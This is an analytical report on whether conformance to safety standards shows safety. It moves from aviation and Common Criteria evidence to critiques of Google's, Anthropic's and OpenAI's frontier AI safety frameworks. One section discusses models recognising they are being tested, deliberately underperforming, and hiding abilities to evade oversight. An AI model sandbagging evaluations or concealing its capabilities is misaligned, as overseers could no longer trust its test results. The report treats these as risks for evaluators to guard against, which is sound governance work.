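Defenders of DO-178B and its successor can point to aviation's safety record. Daniels wrote in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, yet nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure. Holloway had earlier called the evidence of the standard's success "quite strong", adding that software-based warning systems had nearly eliminated a common type of accident in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, credits DO-178 with "an extraordinary safety record".

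Graydon and Holloway find this argument unconvincing. Careful developers might conform to the standard and produce safe software without the standard being the reason it is safe. Some workshop participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Pilots also deserve some of the credit. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 whose flight data unit failed and upset the aircraft in flight. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

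No one has properly measured the correlation between conformance and safety, either. Companies have used several versions of the standard, and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others. Dangerous failures are also meant to be extremely rare. *Bounding the Black Box* gives a limit of one failure per billion hours for a critical function such as flight control. By a common statistical rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. Combining data from many types of aircraft would be quicker, but would mix different programs and different versions of the standard.

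The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. In most of the computer-related incidents Daniels discusses, including an Airbus A320's runway overrun in Warsaw, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. DO-178B may deserve credit for the correct implementation, but passengers' safety also depends on the requirements being right.

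Finally, past success may not carry over to more complex or autonomous systems. None of these objections shows that DO-178B is ineffective. Daniels warns that if nobody knows why the standard works, a company that drops an apparently useless objective could be removing something that matters.

### A later study of certified products

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) have since done a large empirical study of the Common Criteria, *sec-certs*. They collected records of 5,356 active and archived certificates and used software to match the products to a public database of vulnerabilities. They left smart cards out of the main analysis because that industry rarely reports vulnerabilities to the database.

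They found no significant association between a product's EAL and its number of known vulnerabilities (the rank correlation was −0.02, where 0 means no association and −1 a perfect inverse one). But products with higher EALs tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (−0.28). The correlation with severity was −0.34 for the level of vulnerability analysis, which is defined by the requirements whose undefined terms Graydon and Kelly criticised. Evaluators may therefore be applying those undefined terms usefully.

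But the study does not show that stricter evaluation caused the difference. Products with high EALs may be simpler or have more security-conscious developers, and researchers may examine some kinds of product more closely than others. The study also compares certified products only with one another, so it can't show whether certification is better than no certification.

The matching also has limits. Janovsky and colleagues checked a sample of their matches between products and database entries and found 89% correct. They also counted vulnerabilities in parts of a product that the evaluation may have excluded. The evaluation of one certified network camera, for example, assumed that attackers could not connect anything to its local network.

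There seems to be no comparable published study of a software safety standard, although one may exist. Such a study would be harder to do because serious accidents are rare and companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep their defect records private.

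## What does the method show about AI standards and frontier-lab safety frameworks?

Graydon and Kelly's 2013 paper does not discuss AI, so any lesson for AI comes from later authors or from applying the method afresh.

The closest link in the literature is to frontier safety frameworks, the policies AI companies publish for assessing and reducing severe risks from their most capable models. Most center on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for further safeguards. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out that these frameworks contain implicit arguments. A company that releases a model because it tested below every threshold assumes such a model is safe enough.

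Buhl and colleagues add that a company can't make a safety case just by showing that it followed its framework. It must also justify the framework by "explaining why adhering to it implies avoiding unacceptable risk". This is the gap between conformance and safety again, but Buhl and colleagues want companies to write safety cases for particular models, while Graydon and Kelly wanted to find faults in a standard's text. The safety case they sketch starts by defining risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. Buhl and colleagues offer this threshold only as an illustration, but it gives the rest of the argument a definite claim to prove.

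### Capturing one of Google's rules

The example below is this report's own, not an analysis by Graydon and Kelly or by Google. It uses version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

Google assesses its models in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research together with misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions. It sets "critical" capability levels for severe harm and, in some areas, lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm.

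The rule concerns a model that has reached none of these levels. Google deems its risk acceptable "because" such a model should lack the abilities needed to play a substantial part in significant or severe harm. This argument is easy to capture because Google states its reason, which an analyst would otherwise have to guess.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The model's risk is acceptable for further development and deployment | It lacks the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm |
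| It lacks those capabilities | It has reached no critical or tracked level, and a model below every level lacks them |
| It has reached no level | Google's "early warning" tests, with further analysis and outside evaluations as appropriate |
| A model below every level lacks the capabilities | Google's analysis of the main foreseeable paths to harm |

Google's framework requires a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level. For a model below every critical level, the framework requires no justification beyond the argument in the table.

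### Criticising the rule

The clearest problem is that Google's reason covers more kinds of harm than its thresholds do. Google has tracked levels for CBRN weapons and misalignment, but not for cyberattacks or manipulation. A model could therefore help criminals do significant harm online without reaching any level. Google would then deem the model's risk acceptable because it expects the model to lack an ability that the model has.

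The next step is to check this issue against Google's documents. Google writes that it may add tracked levels in other areas, and its other safety practices may deal with lesser cyber risks. But the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one of Google's newest models, assesses tracked levels only for CBRN weapons and loss of control, so the issue stands. Google could fix it by defining tracked levels for the two areas that lack them, or by claiming only that the model can't contribute to *severe* harm in those areas.

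One of Google's thresholds for AI research has a different flaw, which is that it depends on how a model has been used rather than on what it can do. A model reaches it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially as a result. A model that nobody has used yet can't have reached the threshold, however good it is at research, so being below the threshold doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Google also gives no figure for "substantially" in the definition.

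Google partly guards against this by testing research ability directly, setting alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, and having a separate level for models that could replace any of its AI research teams. Still, one finding in the Argon report is that there "is no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. As worded, that describes what is happening now, not what the model could do if Google used it more widely. This issue also remains, though it is less serious than it first looks.

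The thresholds and the tests also share a weakness, because Google derives both from its threat modelling, the analysis of who might cause harm with a model and how. If that analysis missed a route to disaster, a dangerous model might pass every test and stay below every threshold. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, written under an earlier edition of the framework, explains that Google focused on the areas of risk its own experts judged "least remote" and continues to look for others. This is a sensible way to begin, but the argument assumes that those experts missed nothing important, and the rule does not mention that assumption.

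Another assumption is that models perform as well as they can on tests. Applying the rule requires evidence of what a model cannot do, and a poor test result doesn't show that the model is incapable of doing better. Google tries to equip models with suitable tools and computing power, and its alert thresholds leave some margin for error. Neither precaution helps much if a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote, during tests of its behaviour, that it suspected it was being tested.

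The finding casts doubt on the assumption but doesn't show that any of Google's results are wrong, because wondering about a test is different from deliberately failing it, and this was another company's model in a different kind of test. But the assumption affects all the results, including the tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", which is supposed to identify models that can get around basic oversight. A model that hid this ability could make every other result look better than it should.

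The CBRN assessment in the Argon report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, so Google evidently takes the problem seriously. However, its framework's rules on assessment do not require this check. The issue should therefore stay on the list, but narrowed to say that Google should require a check it already does in at least one area.

Under the framework, Google "may engage" outsiders to test its models "where appropriate". The Argon report has sections on independent external testing for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. If Google can arrange this testing for a major model, it is presumably practicable, so the ACARP rule would probably make it compulsory too.

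An analyst should discard an objection that another part of the framework answers. For example, someone who read only the rule might object that Google could test a model once and then keep making it more capable. Elsewhere in the framework, Google commits to checking later versions and to repeating the full assessment if new capabilities could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

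Google's general defence is that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its judgements will often be partly subjective. That is a fair reason for not attaching a precise probability to each threshold, but it doesn't explain why Google justifies the rule by referring to significant harm in areas where it has no threshold for such harm.

### What other critics found

Others have made some of these criticisms without drawing up a captured argument. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews the frameworks of five companies, including an earlier edition of Google's. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, but gives only its named authors' views.

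Their main technical complaint is that companies treat test results as an upper limit on what a model can do, when tests give only a lower limit. They illustrate this by inserting missing words into the companies' sentences. For example, they changed Google's phrase about models that "pose risks of severe harm" to models that "{we assess to} pose" those risks. Google's 2026 rule includes such a qualification, since it applies when an assessment "indicates" that a model has reached no level, but this doesn't make the conclusion that the risk is acceptable any more cautious.

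Collman and colleagues also want companies to estimate the chance that they will overlook a dangerous capability or fail to contain one, and to state how much risk they will accept. They argue that even a guess is useful because others can criticise it and the company can update it. When companies release a model, they already make a judgement about risks nobody has thought of. It seems better to write that judgement down, with a wide range so that it doesn't look far more precise than it is.

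Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligent AI, and they predict that honest estimates would show the companies' plans to be reckless. The point about tests does not depend on that prediction.

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) were more sympathetic. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, they compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ordinary risk-management standards. They credit the companies with useful ideas that those standards lack, such as using early signs of a dangerous capability to trigger deeper tests. They also found that the companies rarely justify their thresholds or explain how test results translate into the likelihood and severity of harm.

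Aviation shows what such an explanation might look like. Its limit on catastrophic failures per flight hour applies whatever the cause, so engineers can compare different dangers on one scale. But nobody can tell whether an AI company's threshold for cyberattacks represents the same risk as its threshold for biological weapons. Ziosi and colleagues describe Anthropic as one of the more explicit companies because it said it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels. This tells readers where the idea came from but doesn't show that the levels are in the right place.

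Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that this is hard because a capability threshold is a stand-in for risk, which also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it. A threshold can therefore mark where harm becomes possible without indicating how likely it is.

They also worry about companies that judge a model by how much risk it adds to the existing level. Once a model has reached one of Google's misuse levels, Google may consider whether rival models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google reasons that one more such model probably adds little risk, which may well be true for a single release. But two companies could each justify a release by pointing to the other's last model, and the total risk would keep rising even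 though every decision looked reasonable. An argument about added risk also needs the premise that the existing level of risk is tolerable, which Google's rule doesn't include.

### What a claim of conformance to an AI standard supports

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that inform the company's approach to safety. This is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work as a whole, of which risk management is only one part. Ziosi and colleagues add that it mainly addresses AI systems with narrow purposes, not general-purpose frontier models.

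An analyst using the 2013 method would first ask what people want conformance to prove. Evidence of conformance could support the claim that a company has an orderly process for setting objectives, assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks from AI. It would not be enough for a customer who takes the certificate to mean that a particular model is safe, because a company could have excellent meetings, records and audits and still set a risk threshold too high. Someone would also have to show that the company chose suitable limits for acceptable risk, applied its process properly to this model and got the right answer.

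OpenAI's claim is weaker than either of these. An approach can be "informed by" a standard without conforming to it.

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard and doesn't create this presumption by itself.

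For a harmonised standard, the main claim to test would be that a conforming system meets particular legal requirements. This is narrower than "the system is safe" and easier to check, because the analyst can compare each clause of the standard with the article it is meant to satisfy. For example, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to reduce a high-risk system's remaining risk to an acceptable level. If a standard required developers only to keep a list of risks, the gap would be obvious. The presumption of conformity would still hold in law, because it determines who has to prove what and adds no evidence about the system. The comparison would not show whether the Act's own requirements are strict enough.

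### Where the comparison weakens

A company writes its own safety framework, decides whether it has complied and can change the rules when they become inconvenient. But the Common Criteria has many authors and users who would notice if one vendor tried to weaken it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 8, is version 3.4, the fifth version in under five months. Anthropic describes one of those updates as revising a threshold.

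OpenAI has also been rewriting its main framework. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company began the rewrite after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Frequent revision could let a company repair the gap in Google's rule within weeks, while users of the Common Criteria waited years for a new edition. But it also makes a captured argument go out of date quickly, so an analyst should compare each version with the one before. If a threshold moves just as a model approaches it, the argument should include the company's reasons for moving it. These documents are short (Google's is 20 pages), so repeating the analysis should take far less than the several weeks that Graydon spent on the Common Criteria.

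Evidence about AI safety techniques is also less settled. Analysts applying ACARP can disagree even about conventional software, and their answers might differ widely for a test of whether a model is hiding its abilities. The checks on logic and wording are more reliable. For example, analysts should agree that staying below a threshold for severe harm does not rule out significant harm.

As with any standard, the text does not show what people do in practice. Recent moves by OpenAI and Anthropic may help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity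 that makes such arguments harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required reviews before staff could use a new model and before its release.

Outsiders have also begun to check both companies' work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a 2025 pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers the selection of external reviewers for its risk reports and their access. OpenAI has gone further by bringing assessors inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for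 delays.

These assessors could learn things that reading a framework can't reveal, such as whether staff ran a test properly or dismissed an awkward result. But they could also confirm that a company followed its rules even if the rules were inadequate. Giving them a captured argument would help them investigate its weakest assumptions as well as the company's compliance.
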